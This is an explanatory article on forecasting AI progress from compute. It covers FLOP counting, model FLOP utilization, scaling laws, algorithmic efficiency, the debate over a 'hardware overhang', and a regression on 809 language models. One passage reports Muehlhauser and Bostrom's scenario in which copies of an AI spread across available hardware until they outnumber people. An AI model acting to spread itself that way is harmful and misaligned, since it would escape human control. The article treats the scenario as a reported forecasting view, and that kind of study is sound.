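# Unused hardware, compute and algorithms in forecasts of AI progress

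## How compute and algorithmic progress are measured

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to modern artificial intelligence (AI). Training a language model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows. Chips are also easier to count than ideas, so many forecasts of AI progress start from the stock of hardware and its growth.

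A forecast of this kind can err because the hardware does not do the work that the forecaster credits it with. Chips sit idle, run far below their rated speed, or serve some purpose other than building better models. It can also err because better software changes what the same hardware achieves. Unused hardware cuts both ways: a forecaster who assumes that it is busy overrates the present effort, while one who ignores it may miss a reserve that somebody could put to work quickly. (Some writers call such a reserve a hardware overhang, though they disagree on what exactly belongs in it.)

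### FLOP, rated speed and achieved speed

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as one instruction. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, counts that instruction as two FLOP because chipmakers' specifications usually do. Some authors count it as one, which halves the total. Others use the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that runs for a day at 1e15 FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros), or 8.64e19 FLOP.

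Developers use FLOP for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model predicts its training text well, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, for a customer or the developer's own tests.

A chip's rated speed is a theoretical peak, and it depends on the number format. For the H100, the Nvidia chip that is the field's standard reference, NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. An asterisk marks this speed, and a datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that the marked speeds assume sparsity, a shortcut for models in which half the parameters are zeros in a fixed pattern. Without sparsity, the speeds halve. Ordinary training doesn't meet this condition, so the figure to use is the "dense" speed of about 989 trillion,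 or 9.89e14 FLOP/s, and the listed figure is too high by a factor of two. The two are easy to confuse, since 1,979 trillion is also the chip's correct dense speed for 8-bit numbers.

Training runs fall well short of even the dense figure. Chips wait for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips over the network, and few workloads divide evenly across thousands of processors. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of the rated speed that goes into the calculations the model needs. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as

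MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP needed per token) ÷ rated FLOP/s

Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 4.2e11 FLOP per token, so an H100 running at its full rated speed would process 2,355 tokens a second. If the H100s in a cluster average 824 tokens a second each, the model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is 35%.

MFU differs from the "GPU utilization" on an operator's monitor. GPU utilization can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip that is moving data in and out of memory still registers as busy. A cluster can be fully booked, show no idle chips, and still deliver a fifth of its rated speed.

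Reported MFU also depends on what is counted. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, and both *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) exclude this repeated work from MFU. The Olmo-core paper also divides by the 16-bit peak for runs in a faster 8-bit format, so those percentages are not shares of the 8-bit peak. The Beam report gives 21% for steady running but 18% when the average includes the slow warm-up after restarts. A forecaster who multiplies by calendar days needs the lower figure and should probably reduce it further, because an average over executed training steps excludes any days on which the cluster executed none.

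Large fleets mix chips of several makes, so analysts measure them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is roughly 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure covers only rated speed. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, counts as one H100 because its rated speed is the same. But Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a lower MFU for the H800 than Epoch AI's usual default because its memory and its links to other chips are slower.

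### Four quantities that forecasts confuse

"AI compute" can mean all the chips in the world, the chips one developer can use, the compute that developer uses for research, or the compute used for one final training run. These amounts differ greatly, and growth in one does not always bring equal growth in the next.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the world total from the dedicated AI chips that the major designers have sold or shipped. Nobody counts these chips directly, so for Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* splits reported revenue by chip model and divides it by estimated prices. This estimate excludes gaming cards, which some AI practitioners use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that an Nvidia chip goes live between half a quarter and two quarters after it is sold.

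Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute a single developer can use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind can't use many of Google's chips, because Google rents them out or needs them for other products. The leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute in the spring of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some chips are hard to classify. For example, when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, OpenAI may be unable to move those chips to research.

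Research compute is all of a developer's compute except what serves its users. It includes the final training runs for released models and experiment compute, which covers tests of new ideas at various scales, synthetic training data generation, and models that are never released. Epoch AI's estimates of chip use combine research and customer inference in one figure, so estimating research compute alone requires assuming a split.

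Denain and Wu estimate that the final run took about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. They count both pre-training (the long first stage on bulk text) and post-training (the later stages that shape the model's behaviour) as part of that run. They warn against treating its share of spending as its share of FLOP. Experiments get fewer useful operations out of each dollar because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so the final run's share of FLOP is likely to be somewhat larger than its share of spending.

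Doubling chip sales therefore implies a doubling of the largest training run only if every share between the two stays constant. Forecasts of model size based directly on chip sales make this assumption, explicitly or implicitly.

### From chips to training FLOP

Once a forecaster has settled how many chips a run will use, the conversion is a multiplication:

training FLOP = number of chips × rated FLOP/s × MFU × seconds

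A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each rated at 9.89e14 FLOP/s, could perform 7.7e26 FLOP in 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at its full rated speed. At 35% MFU, it performs about 2.7e26 FLOP. Other values of MFU change the total, or the time needed to reach the same total, as follows.

| MFU | Achieved speed of the cluster | Training FLOP in 90 days | Days to reach 2.7e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0e19 FLOP/s | 1.5e26 | 158 |
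| 35% | 3.5e19 FLOP/s | 2.7e26 | 90 |
| 50% | 4.9e19 FLOP/s | 3.8e26 | 63 |

An error in any input changes the result by the same factor. Assuming 50% MFU instead of 20% changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5, and mistakenly using the sparse speed as well adds another factor of two.

Analysts also use this formula in reverse, to estimate the compute of training runs whose developers never published a total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of models, works through a 2020 image model that took roughly 2,500 chip-days on the V100, an older Nvidia chip. At 1.25e14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30%, this gives 8.1e21 FLOP. Database entries marked "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and those marked "speculative" by a factor of about 31. GPT-4, for which Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports, is in the speculative group. The historical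 trend that forecasters extend is based partly on estimates like these.

### Counting the work from the model

The other route to training compute needs no knowledge of the hardware, and Epoch AI prefers it where the data exist, because it requires no guess about utilization. The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes in training. Kaplan and colleagues give the reasoning. To make a prediction for one token, the model multiplies and adds once for each parameter, which costs 2N FLOP. It then works backwards through its layers to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, 4N. The sum is 6N per token.

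Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, provide a check on the rule. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, aiming for the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. The rule gives 5.88e23 FLOP for Chinchilla, close to the 5.76e23 they report for Gopher. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.04e23, an eighth too low. That is accurate enough for forecasting, where other inputs are much more uncertain.

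The approximation leaves out the compute used by attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of text the model reads at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put it at under 10% of the total for the models of that time, but the share can be far larger for a model that trains on very long documents. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N should be the number of active parameters.

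Inference needs only the forward pass, about 2N FLOP per token. A model's total inference compute therefore equals its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. Inference matches training in chip time sooner, because it generally runs at a lower MFU.

What the training compute buys is the subject of scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one to more than 400 training runs:

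L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. N and D are parameters and tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers still use this form, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same five constants.

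*Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the values from the original fit as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the correct token. At Chinchilla's ratio of twenty tokens per parameter, the 2.7e26 FLOP from the cluster of 100,000 H100s would train a model with 1.5 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.79 for this model, or a typical probability of 17%. This prediction is less reliable than the one for Chinchilla because it extrapolates further beyond the models in the fit, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters. Neither prediction shows which tasks a model could do.

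A developer can also use the formula to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Minimising L while holding 6ND fixed gives the best N and D for a given C. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in about equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times the parameters and three times the tokens. For the same increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens.

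### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

The newer recipe yields a better model than the older one from the same number of FLOP. This is an example of algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calls one method two times better than another if it achieves the same result with half the compute.

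Suppose a developer needs 1e25 FLOP this year to reach a certain loss, and better methods reduce this to 2.5e24 FLOP two years later. Algorithms have become four times as efficient. If the developer can use 3e25 FLOP by then, its effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since the reference date, is 4 × 3e25 = 1.2e26 FLOP. The new model should be about as good as one trained with 1.2e26 FLOP using this year's methods. A forecaster who counts only physical compute would record a threefold increase and miss that effective compute grew twelvefold.

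Ho and colleagues build the idea into the scaling law by replacing model size N and amount of data D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, even if the real N and D stay the same. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the gains multiply. In the example, methods that doubled the effective value of each parameter and each token over the two years would account for the factor of four.

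Ho and colleagues' definition of algorithmic improvement covers only pre-training. It excludes later techniques, such as better fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason step by step, so estimates based on it can miss part of the progress that users experience. An algorithmic improvement in this sense reduces the number of FLOP a model needs. A gain in MFU also comes from software, but it increases the number of FLOP the chips deliver per day. For example, a program that performs the same attention calculation with less memory traffic raises MFU without changing the number of FLOP the model needs. A forecaster who also counts that program as an algorithmic improvement counts its effect twice.

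Effective compute can be expressed as a single multiplier only if an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and some improvements do not. If the new methods in the example reduced the compute needed by a factor of four at 1e25 FLOP but only a factor of two at 1e22 FLOP, they would be scale-dependent, and a laboratory that tested them only on small models would underestimate their savings at larger scales.

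## The view that far more hardware exists than AI systems use

Effective compute usually grows gradually, as developers buy chips and refine their methods. Some writers argue that it could jump, because the hardware for a far more powerful system already exists and developers need only decide to use it or work out how. If they are right, a forecast that extends the trend in training runs will be too low, possibly by a factor of a hundred or more.

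### The origins of the idea

The argument grew out of a dispute over forecasts that relied on hardware alone. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines reasoning that the roboticist Hans Moravec and others had put forward in various forms. According to this reasoning, computing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within a few decades, and the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attacked the step from hardware to software, since people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it to reach human-level AI.

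Sandberg took this criticism seriously in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of the talk he and Shulman gave. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Progress might depend on rare insights, and on experiments that researchers have to finish before they can plan the next ones. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

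If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on the largest machine its developers can afford, leaving little hardware for more copies, and later growth will keep pace with the supply of new chips. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving long after it is sufficient for human-level AI. Whoever writes the software can then run many copies at once, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg calls this surplus a "hardware overhang". He concludes that an intelligence explosion would start gradually if human-level AI came early and abruptly if it came late. The argument gives pessimists about software a reason to expect a surplus, but it doesn't show that one exists.

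The idea spread among people close to the Singularity Institute, where Shulman worked. Anna Salamon (2011), also of the institute, gave it as one of four reasons to expect rapid progress after the first human-level AI. She wrote that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run such systems at far more than human speed. She and Luke Muehlhauser returned to the idea in a 2012 book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the consequences in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). Copies of the AI could spread across the available hardware until they outnumbered people, and each might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind.

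Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave hardware a place in a general model of how fast a machine could improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the model as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Hardware may have low recalcitrance, because a project could expand its hardware by orders of magnitude just by buying more. The equation is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether hardware would still be this easy to add when a system reached human level.

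### Three meanings of the term

*Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, uses the term in close to its original sense, to describe a situation in which enough hardware already exists to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software for them. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI will be expensive and therefore rare.

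An overhang in this sense can exist even if every chip was busy until the day training ended. The model in the earlier worked example has 1.5 trillion parameters and a training cluster of 100,000 H100s, and it needs about 3e12 FLOP to produce one token. If the cluster switched to inference at an MFU of 10% (an assumed value), it could produce roughly 3.3 million tokens a second, enough for 66,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. A comment on the AI Impacts blog describes this use of the term as "inference is cheap" and notes that it has become less common.

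Many later writers mean instead that developers could quickly enlarge their training runs by using chips, or money for chips, that nobody has yet committed to a single model. Unused hardware in this sense would upset a forecast of training compute most directly.

*Computing Overhang*, a 2012 entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and reasoning, uses "overhang" in a third sense, to mean a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Effective compute would then jump even though the chips stayed the same. A survey of idle hardware would not show whether such a jump was possible.

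*Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) argues that writers should avoid the term or define it whenever they use it. Its author asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, and the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this definition useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, a developer could train such a system on very little hardware, so the statement means nothing unless someone specifies the available methods. The post's best candidate for a standard definition is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Under that definition, a forecaster needs to know how much hardware a laboratory uses and how much it could use, rather than how much exists in the world.

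One reply proposed replacing the single term with two. A "pre-AGI" overhang exists if researchers find an algorithm that leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability in all areas) before they have made training runs as large as they quickly could. A "post-AGI" overhang is the gap in capability between the first AGI system and the better one that improved algorithms could soon produce with the same compute.

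### Jones's forecast of 2020

The case for larger training runs rests on four premises:

1. The hardware exists, or manufacturers could supply it soon.
2. A developer can redirect it to one AI project.
3. Developers hold back for lack of money or belief, and no technical obstacle stands in their way.
4. Performance keeps rising as training runs grow.

Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, made this case in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, published in July 2020, soon after OpenAI described GPT-3. He feared that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

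He began with the cost of GPT-3, which was $5 million for training compute by one estimate, plus perhaps $10 million for labour by his own. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. With budgets that large, spending a billion dollars on a model 100 times larger looked entirely plausible. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology further from market.

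The cost of compute might also fall. The $5 million estimate assumed V100 chips at $10,000 each, running at 30 trillion FLOP/s. If the cost of the chips is spread over a year, that comes to about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. A $1,000 gaming card, rated at 125 trillion FLOP/s on its specialised circuits, would lower that to about $25. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days, so the chips would cost about $3.6 million at the higher price and $90,000 at the lower. Jones doubted that anyone could reach the lower figure in practice, because if they could, something like GPT-3 would have appeared much sooner.

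He then went through what might stand in the way:

| Possible bottleneck | Jones's figures | His judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of the scaling law | Expected at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days | Unsure; the prediction might apply only to short texts |
| Length of text read at once | 2,048 tokens for GPT-3; cost rises with the square of the length | Fixable, but perhaps not within months |
| Training data | 10 trillion tokens for a model 1,000 times larger; the world's 130 million books hold more words than that | Unlikely to bind |
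| Networking | From 500 V100s to 500,000 | Possibly serious; new training methods could take more than months to test |
| Chip supply | GPT-3's chips equal about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales | Several 100-fold projects could exhaust the supply |
| Competition | No patent-like protection for trained models | Unimportant while so much human work remains to replace |
| Cost of inference | 500 pages per dollar; $2 a page for a model 1,000 times larger | Still cheap |

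The forecast was wrong about timing. Nine months later, a reader pointed out that no publicised project had come close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Google had described a model with many times more parameters, but having more parameters does not necessarily mean using more compute. Jones agreed that the post had been "shrill". He still saw a substantial chance of a 10-fold step within 18 months of the forecast, the longest period he thought "measured in months" could cover. He considered a 100-fold step in that time very unlikely. Gopher, which DeepMind announced near the end of those 18 months, used less than twice GPT-3's compute.

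OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, almost three years after it had described GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2e25, roughly 65 times as much. Training compute therefore grew a little over four-fold a year, and at that rate a 100-fold increase takes just over three years. Release dates are only a rough guide to when a developer trained a model, and the estimate for GPT-4 is speculative. Even so, Jones was about right about the size of the increase but badly wrong about how quickly it would happen.

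### Which premises held

The premise about performance held up best. Jones worried that the scaling law might break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's training compute. Gwern Branwen, a writer and early advocate of scaling, replied that this estimate was very vague and that the true limit might be up to 100 times higher. GPT-4's training used an estimated 230,000 petaflop/s-days, well past Jones's figure, and the model was clearly more capable than GPT-3. But developers had changed their methods by then, so GPT-4 doesn't show how far GPT-3's methods would have scaled.

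Hardware was less plentiful than the budgets suggested. Jones's figures imply that one 100-fold project would use about as many chips as Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, and he had predicted several such projects. Redirecting chips from elsewhere was even harder, because the thousands of chips in a training run must exchange results constantly. A gaming card in someone's home or a server in a different building therefore adds little.

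Jones still believed afterwards that AI projects could run on vastly larger budgets, but he thought he had gone wrong by assuming that "convincing the people with those budgets" would be much easier than it was. Branwen had given a similar explanation in the discussion of the post. He thought that DeepMind expected to build general intelligence piece by piece on the model of the brain, that Google's own AI group preferred work with an early practical use, and that only OpenAI had bet on scale. Two years later he reported that both DeepMind and Google's group had moved a long way towards scaling.

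But belief cannot be the whole explanation. According to Branwen, OpenAI had it from the start, yet the company still needed almost three years for its 65-fold increase. It had less money than Google, and it had to obtain the chips and learn to train on far more of them at once. A forecaster who divides a company's budget by the price of a chip leaves out this work, and in 2020 that omission made an increase that would take years seem only months away.

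The episode also bears on an older objection to Bostrom. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) argues that a hardware overhang would require researchers to "leave money on the table" for long periods, and that any promising system would already run near the limit of the hardware its developers could get. A participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group had similarly argued that if hardware is cheap and useful, it would be surprising if a project weren't already using a lot of it. Both are probably right about a technique that everyone knows is promising. But in 2020 most companies did not yet know this about scaling, and they passed up the gains for a year or two, so such a surplus seems to last about as long as people disagree over whether it is worth using.

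### Byrnes's version: an algorithm nobody has found yet

Jones was thinking of chips and money that known methods could use. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, doubts that large language models will lead to human-level AI. He instead expects a new kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, to reach it with far less compute. The chips that companies bought for language models would then be available to run the new algorithm. This is Shulman and Sandberg's software-limited case, except that the surplus is in data centres that companies built for an earlier kind of AI.

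Byrnes thinks today's graphics processors, though not the ideal design, would run a new kind of algorithm well enough once programmers had adapted the software. Graphics processors were designed for video games, and people already run many kinds of AI on them besides neural networks. Byrnes expects programmers to adapt the software early, while the new approach still looks irrelevant to most of the field. Another participant in the discussion agreed that the software could be adapted but thought this could take years if the first version of the algorithm ran very inefficiently.

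It is harder to tell whether such an algorithm exists and how soon anyone will find it. LessWrong's entry argues that evolution produced the brain without insight or a plan, so the brain's algorithms are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce intelligence with a computer. That is a fair reason to think more efficient methods are possible, but it doesn't show when anyone will find them. A reply to *Taboo "compute overhang"* concedes that even someone who knew every possible design for AGI would not know how long researchers would take to discover one. Byrnes's version also assumes that researchers can find the algorithm without large experiments, which is disputed.

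The growth of the industry affects the two versions differently. As developers spend more of their budgets on each training run, they have less room for the sudden jump that Jones feared. But each new data centre adds to the hardware that the kind of algorithm Byrnes describes could use, whether or not the data centre is busy. Showing that developers already use nearly all their chips therefore answers Jones's version but not Byrnes's.

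### From surplus to shortage

Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), on his blog Second Thoughts, argues that the boom of the past few years drew on a surplus that is now running out. The surplus he describes was mostly manufacturing capacity. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, chiefly for video games. They could adapt the designs for AI and shift production from other chips. Large amounts of digital text were also available for training, and most office work had already moved onto computers, where AI could take it over.

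According to Newman, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022 and is doubling every seven months. If both figures are right, growth was faster at first, because doubling every seven months from the start of 2022 to the spring of 2026 gives a factor of only about 170. This growth took years of manufacturing and construction. Spare factory capacity lets the stock of chips grow unusually fast, but it doesn't let a developer multiply the size of a training run overnight.

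Demand has since overtaken supply. Newman attributes this to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own and can use more tokens in a day than a casual chatbot user does in a year. Rental prices for H100s, a four-year-old chip design, had been falling but have begun to rise steeply because customers want every available chip, old or new. AI is also using up some of the slack in chip production. Newman cites one analyst's forecast that AI will take more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the standard computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. On what he calls the conventional view, AI will be using most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing by 2030, and computing capacity will no longer be able to grow at its present rate.

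Rising rental prices for chips are good evidence against a large stock of idle chips, since their owners would compete to lease them out. They are weaker evidence against larger training runs, because operators could move chips from serving customers to training and give up the revenue. How much larger training runs could get this way depends on how developers divide their chips between customers and research.

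### Would a pause build up an overhang?

The idea of an overhang also comes up in debates over whether governments should pause AI development. Jeffrey Heninger describes the concern in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). Suppose a law stopped all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lapsed. Chips would have kept improving, so developers could immediately train models with far more compute than before, and capabilities might jump back to their old trend. On this argument, a pause could be worse than no pause, because safety researchers would have had less time with the most advanced systems than if progress had been steady.

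Heninger looked for precedents in two collections of historical data, one with 135 entries and the other with 21 case studies, and examined several hundred graphs. A precedent would be a technology whose progress stopped for some outside reason while its main input kept improving, and then caught up quickly once the obstacle was gone.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and did not seriously resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get the engines until after 1958. The first jet-powered record came in 1963 and began two years of very rapid gains. The record still did not quite catch up with its earlier trend, and progress then paused again. Few people had spent much money on breaking the record, so developers of a more important technology might have adopted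 the jet engine sooner.

Other candidates were not good examples. Optical cables show a pause and then a full recovery, but the pause happened because a new generation of cable needed three changes at once, which was technically difficult. For the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, Heninger could find no usable data on production costs, and people drank less after the ban than before it.

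Heninger offers three explanations for the lack of precedents. First, governments rarely lift a ban completely. When biologists ended their temporary halt on recombinant DNA experiments in 1975, strict guidelines replaced it. Second, a ban drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled people. Third, the input, which for AI is hardware, may not keep improving at the same rate during a ban, because AI companies are among the main buyers of graphics processors and the only market for Google's TPUs. Heninger still considers an overhang plausible, but thinks it more likely that progress after a pause would resume at its old pace or more slowly.

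A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that AI may differ from most technologies, whose progress usually depends on research into the technology itself, which a ban would stop. If AI depends mainly on compute, the reader argued, the critical input could keep getting cheaper throughout the pause. In a LessWrong discussion of the same article, Heninger allowed that the US Navy between the world wars might show something similar to an overhang, but he saw no such pattern in the other great powers' navies and thought that the international situation determined their size.

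The reply about compute identifies the weak point in the historical comparison, but it holds only if demand for chips survives the pause, which depends on what the law forbids. A ban only on new training runs would let companies keep selling the models they already had, and with agents in such demand they would probably keep buying chips. If capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would grow almost 400-fold in five years, though Newman's own account of the factories suggests that it could not keep up that pace. A ban that also covered the use of advanced models would remove much of the reason to buy chips, so the surplus would be smaller when the ban ended.

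## The view that growth in compute sets the pace

A hardware overhang matters only if capability rises with compute, so that a developer who suddenly gets more chips can soon train a much better model. Many forecasters accept that premise, whether or not they think any chips are idle. They regard growth in compute as the main cause of past AI progress and the best single guide to future progress.

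### The case for compute

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a program by reward), gave the best-known statement of this view in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He reviewed about seventy years of work on problems such as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers kept trying to build human expertise into their programs. This usually helped at first, but simpler methods based on search or learning overtook it once computers were fast enough. Sutton argued that researchers plan around the computers they have, although far more computation will be available a few years later, and that methods able to use it eventually do better.

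Sutton offered no formula relating compute to ability. Scaling laws come closer to providing one, and forecasters have nothing comparable that relates ability to the number of researchers or the quality of their ideas.

Compute has also grown steadily enough to extrapolate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown five-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four-fold to six-fold), doubling every 5.2 months. In 2024 Epoch AI had put the rate at about four-fold, already faster than the spread of mobile phones in the 1980s (two-fold a year) or the growth of genome sequencing from 2008 to 2015 (3.3-fold). Over six years, four-fold annual growth multiplies compute by about 4,000, and five-fold growth by almost 16,000.

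Most of this growth comes from larger budgets. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured trend. If budgets stopped growing, better chips alone would raise training compute by only about 50% a year.

### A regression on 809 language models

Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token, which differs from what users care about. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, instead studied scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly from a public leaderboard of downloadable models. They calculated training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters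 and D is the number of training tokens. Developers of closed models rarely publish either number, so for those models they used estimates from the website lifearchitect.ai. They excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data do not cover the compute these models use while answering.

The regression has the form

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + residual

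where y is the score after a correction for guessing and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would take a model from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

The period effect measures what models from all developers gained at a given level of compute, and Mertens and colleagues interpret it as shared algorithmic progress. It rose by 0.69 between the first period (to September 2023) and the last (from July 2024). Dividing this by β gives 0.88 powers of ten, so the same score took about 7.5 times less compute in the last period. The developer effect is whatever lets one company consistently get more from its compute than another, which the paper's title calls "secret sauce". Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about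 60 times as efficiently. The residual covers everything specific to one model.

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the differences in performance. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14–18% to company-specific effects in their summary, though their detailed results range from 14% to 34% depending on which models they include. Shared progress explains 3–10%. Much of the rest is unexplained by these factors. Models from the same company can differ widely, with those at the 90th percentile turning compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

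At the frontier, however, they conclude that 80–90% of performance follows from compute. They base this on comparing the best model in their data from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compared the first model to reach a modest score of 15%, Google's Flan-UL2, with the smallest that later did so, Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 (30.2% to 84.6%) | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B (16.6% to 18.0%) |
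|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, as reported | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The frontier result differs from the result for all models because it compares two models whose compute, on the study's figures, differs by a factor of 5,000, or 3.7 powers of ten. A shared gain of 0.88 powers of ten is small next to that difference. The result for all models concerns the spread among hundreds of models, many of which used similar amounts of compute and so must differ for other reasons. Many leaderboard entries are also modified copies of the same base model, with 770 entries derived from 211 base models. The study gives each copy the token count of its base, so compute cannot explain why one copy scores higher than another of the same size.

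Below the frontier, the training compute needed for a given level of performance fell sharply. Minitron matched Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. Part of that reduction comes from how the compute was counted. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger trained model, then briefly retraining it with the larger model as its teacher. The 6ND rule, which estimates compute as six times parameters times training tokens, counts only the retraining and leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

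### How far to trust the frontier result

Compute has grown and methods have improved over the same period, so it is hard to separate their effects from each other or from that of calendar time. The largest models tend to be recent and to come from rich companies with strong engineers. If those companies save their best methods for their largest runs, the regression will attribute some of the benefit of the methods to compute. Mertens and colleagues tried quarterly periods and smooth time trends in place of their three long periods, and the results hardly changed. This helps with errors of timing, but it can't separate the effect of good methods from that of large runs when the two always occur together.

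The shared gain also depends heavily on the sample. Applying the study's conversion to its other coefficients gives a gain of about 2.2-fold for the 122 models from major developers, and about 51-fold for the larger half of those models. Both figures have wide margins of error, but the larger half is nearest the frontier, and its estimated benefit from ten times the compute is also much smaller, at 0.47 instead of 0.79.

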